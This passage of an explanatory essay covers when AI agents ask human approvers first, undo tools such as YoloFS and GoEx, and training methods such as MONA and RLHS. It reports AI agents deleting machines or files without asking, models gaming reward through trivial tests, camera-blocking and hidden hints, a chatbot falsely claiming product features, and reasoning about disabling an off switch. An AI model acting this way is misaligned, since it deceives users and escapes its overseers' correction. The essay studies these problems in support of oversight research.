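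### An AI that chooses whether to ask

In these examples, the person decides whether to wait. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when an AI would choose to let a person stop it. They were responding to an old worry that an AI with any fixed goal has a reason to resist being turned off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, but its sole aim is to produce as much value for her as possible. It has three choices:

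- It can act at once, which gives the human U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
- It can tell her what it intends to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or presses the off switch, which gives her 0.

If the human always chooses correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so asking her has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Without her answer, the robot can expect at most max(E[U], 0). The gain from asking is therefore E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0). This is the quasi-option value again, with the human's answer in place of the information that arrives during the delay.

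Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this gain is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U might be positive or negative. The gain equals the smaller of the expected harm the human would stop and the expected benefit the human would let through. For the clinic's deletion, these are 0.3 × 200 = 60 and 0.7 × 100 = 70, so asking is worth 60.

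The result depends on the human's answer being related to U, the action's value to the human. The robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone only because it treats the human's decision to press it as evidence that the action was a mistake. Lightning could also turn the robot off, but it would strike during good actions as often as bad ones, so the robot has good reason to protect itself from it.

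A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking a perfect judge, and it does worse by asking one who sometimes gets it wrong. Designers might therefore want to make robots less certain, but too much uncertainty makes them less useful. In simulations, a robot that was less certain than its evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

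The game shows why an AI that wanted what its principal wants, but knew it might be mistaken about what that is, would ask before acting. It doesn't show that today's agents reason this way. When OpenAI's agent couldn't find the virtual machines it was looking for, it substituted others without asking.

### Approvers who make mistakes

Real approvers make mistakes, and the same formula can account for them. Suppose the manager approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones. For the deletion, the good plans she approves contribute 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63 and the bad ones contribute 0.3 × 0.3 × (−200) = −18. The total is 45, so asking her is worth 35 more than acting at once. The table compares her with other approvers, before subtracting the loss from the delay. Two rows use the error rates of volunteers whom Hossain and colleagues asked to judge an agent's requests.

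| Approver | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Expected value | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| Fallible manager | 90% | 30% | 45 | 35 |
| Volunteers who saw a statement of consequences | 85.8% | 24.2% | 45.5 | 35.5 |
| Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 31.2 | 21.2 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 10 | 0 |
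| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 5 | −5 |

Even the volunteers who approved more than half of the unsafe requests would be worth asking about a plan this risky. Asking someone who approves everything would not be, because it takes time and never stops a bad plan.

The coin flipper represents anyone whose answer is unrelated to whether the plan is good. Asking such a person can't improve on acting at once, however carefully she reads, and each refusal loses 10 on average. If the manager knows nothing about the state of the copy, asking her immediately is of little use, but asking her after the staff have compared the databases is very useful. Much of the clinic's gain from advance approval therefore depends on what she can find out before she answers.

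Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a formula for fallible humans too. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions follow U to some degree, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If she is no more likely to approve good actions than bad ones, the first term is zero and the robot does better without her.

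The researchers also analyzed the case of a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That assumption is generous for people who approve an agent's requests by reflex, because they may approve deleting a database as quickly as copying a table.

### Approvers who know less than the agent

If the agent has run its own checks and is 97% confident that the copy is complete, deleting at once is worth 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 200 = 91. Asking the fallible manager first is worth 85.5, which is 5.5 less, because she still refuses one good plan in ten and there are now few bad plans for her to stop.

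Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this implication of their argument, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off for designers. A robot that is too certain of what a person wants, and knows that she is irrational, has less reason to let her switch it off. One that is too uncertain will defer to her but be too inefficient to be useful.

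*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates her preferences to a robot, which uses them to estimate how much she would value an action. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about that estimate. The paper advises against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

Even if the agent knows more than the manager overall, it may still have good reason to ask her first, because she may know something relevant that it doesn't. An agent can be much better than she is at comparing databases and still not know about the clinic's dispute with an insurer. When she has such knowledge, her refusals would be more informative than her overall error rate suggests, especially if the agent told her what it had already checked so that she could concentrate on the rest.

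The 97% is also the agent's own estimate, and the agent may be overconfident. If the true probability of a complete copy is only 70%, asking gains 35. If the agent is right, asking loses 5.5. Asking is therefore better on average if the chance of overconfidence is more than 5.5 in 40.5, or about one in seven. The manager would need a long track record for the agent to rule out a chance that high.

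An agent that can find things out may also have less reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human is the only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, investigate, and then decide. The agent might learn about the dispute by reading the clinic's letters to insurers, but it would be better for it to read them and then ask the manager than to read them instead of asking her.

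### When waiting does permanent harm

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein's main example is climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone is sure how bad warming will be. The judge Richard Posner compared early cuts to buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. But firms can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions either, which is a reason to wait. Fisher wrote that, in the abstract, it isn't clear whether irreversibility favors acting early or waiting. Sunstein concludes that people often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility" and have to weigh how likely and how large the losses are on every side.

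Sunstein (2003) criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which tells people to avoid any step that might cause significant harm. He called it "literally paralyzing" because every step carries some risk, and so does doing nothing. A manager who refused every irreversible action would have the same problem.

Suppose the clinic's old server runs outdated software, and each month there is a 5% chance that someone steals the patients' records, which would cost the clinic $1.5 million. Theft, like deletion, is irreversible. Waiting a month then costs an average of $75,000, which is more than the $60,000 it gains. Deleting now is worth $10,000, and waiting is worth −$5,000.

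The arithmetic accounts for Sunstein's objection as long as the manager includes the theft among the harms of waiting. She could easily leave it out, because the plan lists the deletion as a step but doesn't mention the theft. Asking "What could go wrong if I say no?" would help. She might also find a way to avoid both losses, such as disconnecting the old server from the internet for the month.

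People sometimes want to give up flexibility. Sunstein points to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, and calls the benefit of such arrangements *precommitment value*. Suppose the clinic has promised to erase some patients' records at their request. Keeping a copy in case it proves useful would preserve an option the clinic promised to give up.

### Degrees of irreversibility

A strict division into reversible and irreversible acts would misclassify most acts. Every act is irreversible in the sense that nobody can get back the time it took, but in another sense very few are. The OECD observes that people can regrow a cleared forest to look much like the old one, although its ecology will differ. Sunstein suggests asking what it would cost to reverse an act instead of whether it is possible.

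The clinic's example can show how this affects the value of asking. Suppose that a specialist firm could recover the deleted database for a price. If the copy turned out to be incomplete, the clinic would pay that price instead of losing 200. Asking a perfect approver is worth 30% of whatever a mistake costs, since that is the chance of one:

| Cost of undoing a bad deletion | Value of asking first |
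|---|---|
| 200 (no cheaper than the harm itself) | 60 |
| 50 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.5 |

If a month's delay costs 4, waiting is worthwhile only when undoing the deletion would cost more than about 13. This assumes somebody notices the missing records while the firm can still recover them.

Irreversibility doesn't matter much when the harm is small. Sunstein's example is having a wisdom tooth removed, which is permanent but which few people regret. The clinic's email to its patients can't be unsent either, which matters little if the message is routine and accurate but is serious if the agent attaches the wrong file.

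An act can also be technically easy to reverse but hard for people to bring themselves to reverse. American law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that letting an agency begin without the study does harm, partly because people are reluctant to tear down what they have already built. The clinic can switch back to its old database as long as it exists, but once the staff have spent three months learning the new one, the manager may find it hard to propose going back. To have a real choice, she needs to decide before the training begins.

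Some losses also can't be fully measured in money. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore what was there before or if the available remedies are inadequate. If one of the missing records lists a patient's penicillin allergy and the patient dies as a result, the clinic can pay compensation, but that would not make up for the death. The clinic still has to decide how much caution is justified, because a manager who treated the risk as infinitely bad could never replace a database.

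### How large the gain is in practice

Economists have written about quasi-option value far more often than they have estimated it, and their estimates vary widely. The OECD's review covers only a few estimates. One study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty about a forest's value justified preserving more of it. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to people in other countries.

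A survey about Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. Economists asked 158 people what they would pay to improve the lake's water now, and how much giving up the chance to spend a year learning whether the improvement was worth it lowered that amount. The reduction was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay. Residents of a city in Sardinia were willing to pay more for plans to restore a nearby wetland if the plans allowed for learning about it before taking irreversible steps. Both studies measured what people said they would pay, and the Iowa survey was small.

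*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn from a remote part of Mexico. Plant breeders might use it to develop corn that grows back every year, but not if someone clears its habitat first. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. If the land was preserved at first, people could still develop it later if the plant turned out to be useless. The quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so developing the land immediately was worthwhile only if it brought in at least that much more than preservation in the first period.

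Some evidence suggests that companies take the value of waiting into account. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to invest in capacity, and found that it explained both the size and timing of their investments well.

The Costa Rican result may apply to the clinic, although none of these studies concerns software and a clinic can usually learn about its own database faster than biologists can learn about a forest. The manager's calculation relies on a guess that missing records would cause a loss of 200. If she raised that figure to 250, the expected value of deleting at once would fall from 10 to −5, and she would have reason to keep the old database for now even without considering quasi-option value.

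## Undoing AI actions so that review can come afterward

Having the agent ask first adds little when a mistake is easy to undo, and the clinic can often make mistakes easier to undo. If its software keeps the old database recoverable, the manager can let the agent delete it and judge the deletion by what happens next.

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early and clear argument for building software that can undo an AI's actions, so that people can review them afterward. People usually checked a language model's code before running it, although code is hard to understand by reading. Patil and colleagues argued that it is often much easier to run the code and check what it did, just as tasting a cake is probably better than checking the recipe. They conceded that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report. A reader can't tell from a finished report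 whether the auditor skipped half the invoices.

Running unchecked code is risky. GoEx, a prototype for web services, databases and files, provides an undo for every action that can be reversed and limits the damage from those that can't.

### Ways to keep an act reversible

| Method | At the clinic | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Staging: holding changes apart from the real data until someone applies them | The agent's deletion hides the old database but leaves it on the disk | Every change has to pass through the software that holds it |
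| Snapshot: saving a state so that people can return to it | The software saves the billing rules before each change | Nobody has done work since then that going back would erase |
| Compensating action: a second act that offsets the first | The clinic refunds a patient it overcharged | The second act has to exist and succeed |
| Delayed sending | Emails to patients wait in a queue for an hour | Somebody has to look at the queue in time |
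| Damage limit | The agent can send only 20 bills under a new rule before a person checks them | The agent must be unable to change the limit |

GoEx offers two kinds of undo for databases. In one, the database holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts or cancels them. This is reliable, but other users may have to wait. In the other, the change takes effect at once and a language model writes a command to reverse it, which GoEx tests on a small mock database. This is faster, but the model may get the reversal wrong. Even "delete the message" is an incomplete way to undo "send a message", because it doesn't specify how many messages to delete.

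According to *POLAR* (2026), systems for AI agents have borrowed compensating actions from the Saga pattern, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step of a long job has its own compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs these in reverse order. This rarely restores the original state exactly; for example, a patient who gets a refund after two weeks has still gone without the money in the meantime.

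Combining these methods can cause new mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a snapshot can repeat actions that have already affected the outside world, unless the software recorded them. If the clinic's agent crashes after refunding a patient, and the software restarts it from a snapshot taken before the refund, it may refund the patient again.

Gmail lets people cancel an email for up to 30 seconds, which is too short for a manager who checks the agent's work once a day. A blog post by miclchen, *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, suggests turning an agent's emails into drafts that a person reviews in batches. The author guesses that 20 routine actions would take two to five minutes to review. However, the agent may treat a draft as sent and follow up on an email the recipient never received.

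When an action can't be undone, GoEx limits what the agent can reach. An agent asked to send a Slack message gets the user's Slack login but not their bank login. The prototype chooses logins crudely, by looking for the service's name in the request.

### One deletion, from request to reversal

YoloFS, a system for managing files, combines staging with snapshots. Its name comes from "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent run without asking permission. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe how it sits between the agent and the disk. Suppose the clinic's old database is a single file and the agent runs a command to delete it:

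1. YoloFS checks its rule for that file. If the rule is "ask", the command waits for the manager's answer. If it is "allow", the command goes ahead.
2. YoloFS marks the file as absent in its own map of the disk and records the deletion in a log. The file itself stays where it was.
3. The agent sees the disk through this map, so to the agent the file is gone, and it carries on with its work.
4. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what the command changed. If the agent meant to delete something else, it can go back to the previous snapshot. The log keeps the abandoned steps, so the manager can still find out about them.
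5. When the agent finishes, the manager sees a list of changes that includes the deleted database. If she aborts, YoloFS discards its map and the disk is as it was before. If she commits, YoloFS deletes the file for real. The agent can't do either.

The manager reviews work the agent has already done and approves its effects before they become real. She can judge a list of changed files, whereas a plan would give her only a forecast. But she can't tell from the list whether the new database is missing any records, and after she commits, YoloFS no longer protects the old one.

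### What the tools achieve

To find out what goes wrong without such tools, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. They could tell whether the damage was reversible in 180 cases. In 40% of these, people permanently lost some or all of the data. The damage took substantial effort to repair in another 29% and was easy to repair in the remaining 31%. The share of permanent losses among all accidents is probably lower, since few people post about files they easily restored.

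The researchers then gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed files, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any. In the remaining three, it took the changes to be part of the task. One script, for example, copied a program's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The researchers classify these three as correctable by the user but didn't test whether users would notice the damage.

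On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and it needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. These averages count only the times when the agent could not continue without the user, so they exclude the final review.

Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere built a similar tool, which they describe in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*. A user types "ef" before a command, which then runs in a private view of the computer. Ef lists the files that the command would change, and the user can apply all, some or none of the changes. Scripts written by ChatGPT took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long to run with ef, and some other uses took up to 8.3 times as long. Ef saved one scholar from losing several images of hieroglyphs when an AI model gave different images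 the same name. The tool is meant to protect against accidents, and its makers don't claim that it can stop a malicious program designed to get around it.

These tools mainly protect files on the computer where they run, so they would not have saved the remote machines that OpenAI's agent deleted by mistake. Undo is rare elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to undo outside effects such as payments.

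Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools that agents can use. They count an action as fully reversible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person in charge can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labeled 115 irreversible, though these labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and in most of the other cases Sufi rated the tool harder to undo.

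### Repairing what nobody can roll back

When an action can't be undone, an agent may still be able to repair some of the harm. To study what people want from a repair, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked 230 people to compare 1,130 pairs of repair plans for imagined accidents caused by an agent. Participants tended to favor fast, narrowly targeted plans over plans that were more thorough or did more to prevent a repeat. Their priorities varied with the situation. In mental health support, for instance, they cared more about clear communication and consulting the user.

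People often disagreed, too. Two people judged each of 130 pairs of plans, and their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both plans in a pair were equally popular overall, that means they chose the same plan about 58% of the time. The preference for quick repairs could also mislead the clinic. Refunding only the patients who complained about a wrong bill is quick, but it leaves out everyone who paid without noticing the error.

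The researchers then tested agents on 50 tasks that began after an agent had done some harm, such as posting a spreadsheet of employees' details in a public channel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked either alone or with a small model, trained on the people's judgments, that picked the best of ten repair plans. People who compared the finished repairs preferred those made with the small model about 67% of the time. When a model instead picked the plan using written criteria, they preferred the result to the unaided agent's 61% of the time. These figures don't measure how often a repair worked. The agent also knew from the start of every task that something had gone wrong, whereas in practice somebody has to notice that first.

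### How much a reviewer has to catch

How often must a reviewer notice? In the clinic's example, deletion gains 100 with a 70% chance and loses 200 with a 30% chance, and asking the fallible manager first is worth 45. Suppose the clinic now has an undo that cuts the loss on a bad deletion from 200 to 20, provided that a reviewer catches it in time. If d is the share of bad deletions the reviewer catches, letting the agent act and reviewing afterward is worth

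0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × [20d + 200(1 − d)] = 10 + 54d

This is more than 45 when d is more than 35/54, or about 65%. The manager stops 70% of bad plans when she reviews plans in advance. A reviewer who checks afterward can catch a slightly smaller share and still get a better overall result, because reviewing afterward doesn't block any good plans.

When the reviewer wrongly undoes a good deletion, the clinic can usually delete the database again. If the reviewer also makes this mistake with one good deletion in ten, at a cost of 20 each time, the reviewer has to catch 67% of bad deletions. If the clinic never tries again, the reviewer has to catch 80%.

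The quality of the undo matters more:

| Loss on a bad deletion that the reviewer catches | Share of bad deletions the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 80 | 97% |
| 100 | Even 100% is not enough |

There is little evidence on how much reviewers catch. In the public reports where Zhong and colleagues knew when the user noticed the damage, 83% of users noticed at once. That figure is probably too high, because damage that nobody notices rarely gets reported. Claude Code reversed damage in eight of 11 tasks (73%), but each project had at most 41 lines of code, and with so few tasks its true success rate could easily be below 65%.

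The clinic can catch more errors in time by keeping the old database for longer. Suppose the new database is missing five patients, each of whom has a 2% chance of visiting in any month, and staff notice a gap only when one of the five turns up. If the clinic keeps the old database for 90 days, the chance that anyone notices in time is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. Reaching 65% would take more than ten months. If 200 patients were missing, the chance would be 98% within the first month. A reviewer who compares the old database with the new one can find missing patients without waiting for one to visit.

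### What undo can't reach

Staging holds back changes to files, but it can't undo a read. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. Repairs can't undo a read either. For example, an agent can delete a spreadsheet from a public channel, but some colleagues may have already opened it.

Undoing an AI's action also doesn't undo the harm it has already done to people. If a doctor treats patients for three weeks using incomplete records, restoring the records doesn't change the treatment they received.

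Other people may act on what the agent did before the clinic can undo it. An insurer that receives strange bills may open an investigation, and may not close it when the clinic withdraws the bills. People also add their own work to whatever the agent changed. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file to its state before an agent's edit erased the work someone else had since done on it. Removing only the agent's edit worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Restoring last Monday's snapshot of the clinic's records could likewise erase every appointment that staff had entered since.

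An agent can also destroy what is needed to undo its work. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent deleted a large number of files and then crashed, and the user also lost the checkpoints needed to recover them. The clinic should keep its saved copy where the agent has no permission to write.

Finally, Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may have less incentive to prevent harm once they have tools to undo it. If the clinic started accepting riskier plans and the share of bad ones rose from 30% to 40%, the arrangement would be worth about 27 instead of 45 with a reviewer who catches 65% of bad plans.

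## Training AI on approval or on results

Before a clinic uses an AI agent, the agent's developer has judged its behavior many thousands of times in training. Like the clinic, the developer has to choose whether to judge an action by how good it looks beforehand or by its results.

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI tries actions, receives a score called a *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward can come from a person, from software that runs a test, or from another AI model that imitates people's ratings. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that come after it. If an agent changes a billing rule in March and insurers pay more claims in June, training makes the agent more likely to make changes like the one in March, even if nobody can explain why it worked.

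Training on results lets an AI discover plans that its developers would not have thought of, including bad ones. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the developers wanted. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping complaints low could make the complaint form hard to find.

### Rewarding what an overseer approves of

In 2014 Christiano proposed an alternative, the *approval-directed agent*. At each step, it estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would make the moves its overseer considers good, which may not be the best ones. But Christiano expected errors in the setup to do less damage. If a lazy overseer rated actions carelessly, the agent would be careless too and somebody would probably notice, whereas an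 AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

Ought made a broader case in 2022 for supervising AI's process instead of its outcomes, partly because outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody training an AI to forecast a vaccine's effects over several decades can wait to see them. But people often trust work before seeing its results because they understand its parts and how they fit together, as engineers did with the plan for the James Webb Space Telescope. An AI reviewing research on iron supplements for a patient could find the studies, check whether each one tested similar people, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A person can judge each of these steps without learning whether the supplements helped.

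The other reason was that AI systems will game measures of outcomes. These measures only approximate what people want, and a capable enough AI may find it easier to raise its score by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job well.

Ought also recognized that developers would be tempted to train on outcomes anyway, because they can almost always improve a single metric by tuning the whole system to it, although the separate steps then stop making sense on their own. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. Ought described a compromise for its AI business adviser, in which a model trained on long-term results chooses among actions that people consider about equally good beforehand.

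Research on mathematics gives some support to both kinds of training. Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that feedback on every step of a model's reasoning worked better than feedback on the final answer alone, according to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026). But *VeriGate* (2026) points out that rewards for final answers are hard to game when the software that checks them is trustworthy. The models that score individual steps are themselves trained, so they can be biased and an AI can learn to exploit them.

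Training on results can also make a model better at judging process. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that were rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work but got better at finding its first mistake. On records of agents' work, their accuracy at finding that mistake rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. The gains were larger in mathematics, where judging an answer usually means checking each step. An agent, however, may fail because it never did something, which leaves no visibly wrong step to find.

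*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an exact condition for when rewarding an agent's steps leads to the best final result. Every behavior that earns the highest total reward across the steps must also produce the best outcome. If a thorough check and a superficial one tie for the highest total reward, but only the thorough one leads to the best outcome, the condition fails and the agent may learn either.

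### MONA

Rewarding each step doesn't prevent reward hacking if training still credits early steps with later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) removed that credit in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval").

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

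r₀ + A

where A is the overseer's approval, meaning her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. The overseer rewards the step itself and adds her forecast of its later usefulness. She can research the question for weeks or ask the agent to explain itself, but she can't check what the action actually led to.
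3. Training strengthens or weakens the step according to that total, and ignores every later reward.
4. The agent takes its next step, and the overseer judges that one separately.

The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer sees why each step helps. But training gives it no reason to take a step that pays off only through a later reward the overseer didn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this for MONA, showing that an agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence its present situation and reward, but not later ones. The agent still has an incentive to make its present step look better to the overseer than it is.

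In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a program. Another model scored each test from 0 to 1 for whether it was valid and correct, ignoring whether the tests covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. If the program has to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, ten triangles with two equal sides make correct tests, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all.

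The first reward counted a tenth as much as the second. Suppose, with invented pass rates, that the model's program passes 60% of thorough tests and 100% of easy ones:

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

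Ordinary training rewards the model for easy tests. MONA doesn't reward easy tests or thorough ones, so it doesn't train away any good habits the model started with. An overseer who wanted thorough tests would still have to reward them.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using the same feedback. With ordinary training, the models learned to write easy tests, scored well in training, and did badly on a separate set of good tests. The models trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on the separate tests. The researchers had designed the task so that hacking would be rewarded and easy to see, and had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. The experiment shows that this kind of hacking can happen and that MONA can prevent it, but it provides little evidence of how common such hacking is.

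In another experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent should score once. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data that the original researchers released. With ordinary training, a neural network cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

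The overseer in this experiment already knew the right answer, because its approval was calculated from the intended solution. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent often needed credit for rewards several steps ahead to do the job well. But when it got credit for rewards too far ahead, it learned to block the camera.

Heath tried a more realistic overseer, made of two simple models trained on samples of play to recognize intended behavior and cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. The training was hundreds of times shorter than the original. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating may only mean that the agent had learned very little.

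### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection disappears if the overseer's approval of an action depends on the action's outcome. In a third experiment, the agent had to summarize a case, leaving out a fact it was forbidden to use, and then decide the case from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of the summary on how well a second, fixed model decided the case from it. The agent learned to hint at the forbidden fact through the tone of its summary, and the second model acted on the hint.

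They list six ways of arriving at approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer judges a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| She predicts whether it would help her finish the job herself | The agent can't learn plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful it will be if the agent carries on | She can approve only what she can see the point of |
| She asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | They may foresee a high score without telling her that it comes from cheating |
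| She finishes the job in a simulation and looks at the result | The agent can nudge her into cheating without realizing it |
| She lets the agent finish the job in a simulation | The agent can learn any form of cheating that works in the simulation |
| She lets the agent finish the job in the real world | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting a step's usefulness, without watching what the agent does next, will often be the best compromise.

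### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the programming agent sometimes wrote a long list of special cases that returned the expected answer to each test. The final scoring rules removed the benefit of doing this by penalizing long programs. Developers can also make steps smaller, so that a person can judge each one accurately and no single step can do much damage.

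MONA also discourages good plans that nobody understands. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who approved moves in advance would have discouraged it. Go has a perfect measure of success, so MONA would have had no benefit to offset that loss. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA when people trust neither the measure of success nor their own ability to judge the steps along the way. In 2025 they advised against using it on that year's systems, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

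Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that the benefits of short-sighted training are too small to justify its drawbacks. An overseer who has to rate an agent's email as soon as it is written must guess its effect, whereas in ordinary training she can wait for the reply. Ngo also doubted that rating actions by their predicted effects protects her from manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge how well the first paragraph serves the book, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the rest contains clever propaganda, predicting it may sway her. If she can't predict it in that much detail, Ngo argued, she can't teach the agent to write a book that depends on such details.

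I think Ngo's objection is strong for novels but weaker for the clinic, because the manager can tell that comparing two databases before deleting one is useful without predicting every later command. The objection gets stronger the more an agent's success depends on long chains of unusual steps.

### Showing the evaluator what happened

When people rate an AI's work before they see the results, they rely on a forecast of those results, which the AI may have influenced. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A chatbot can earn a good rating by making the user too optimistic about the results.

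Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A simulated customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see, then buys one or buys nothing. In the usual method, the customer rates the chatbot at this point. In *Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation*, or RLHS, a language model first simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out that the television isn't 8K, and then the customer rates the chatbot.

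The researchers also scored how well each customer actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 gets 0.8. During training on immediate ratings, the ratings rose while this score fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. During training with simulated hindsight, both the ratings and the score rose.

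A language model played the customers during training, so the researchers tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Each person talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
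|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Judging by the first row alone, the two chatbots look equally good. The effects of the training also carried over to other subjects. On a benchmark that measures how well models avoid making things up, the average score was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with simulated hindsight.

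This can work even if the simulated results aren't perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot can't improve them by exaggerating. It can't, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. Shopping is an easy case, though, since a single fact determines whether the purchase was a mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

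### Misleading forecasts and gamed results

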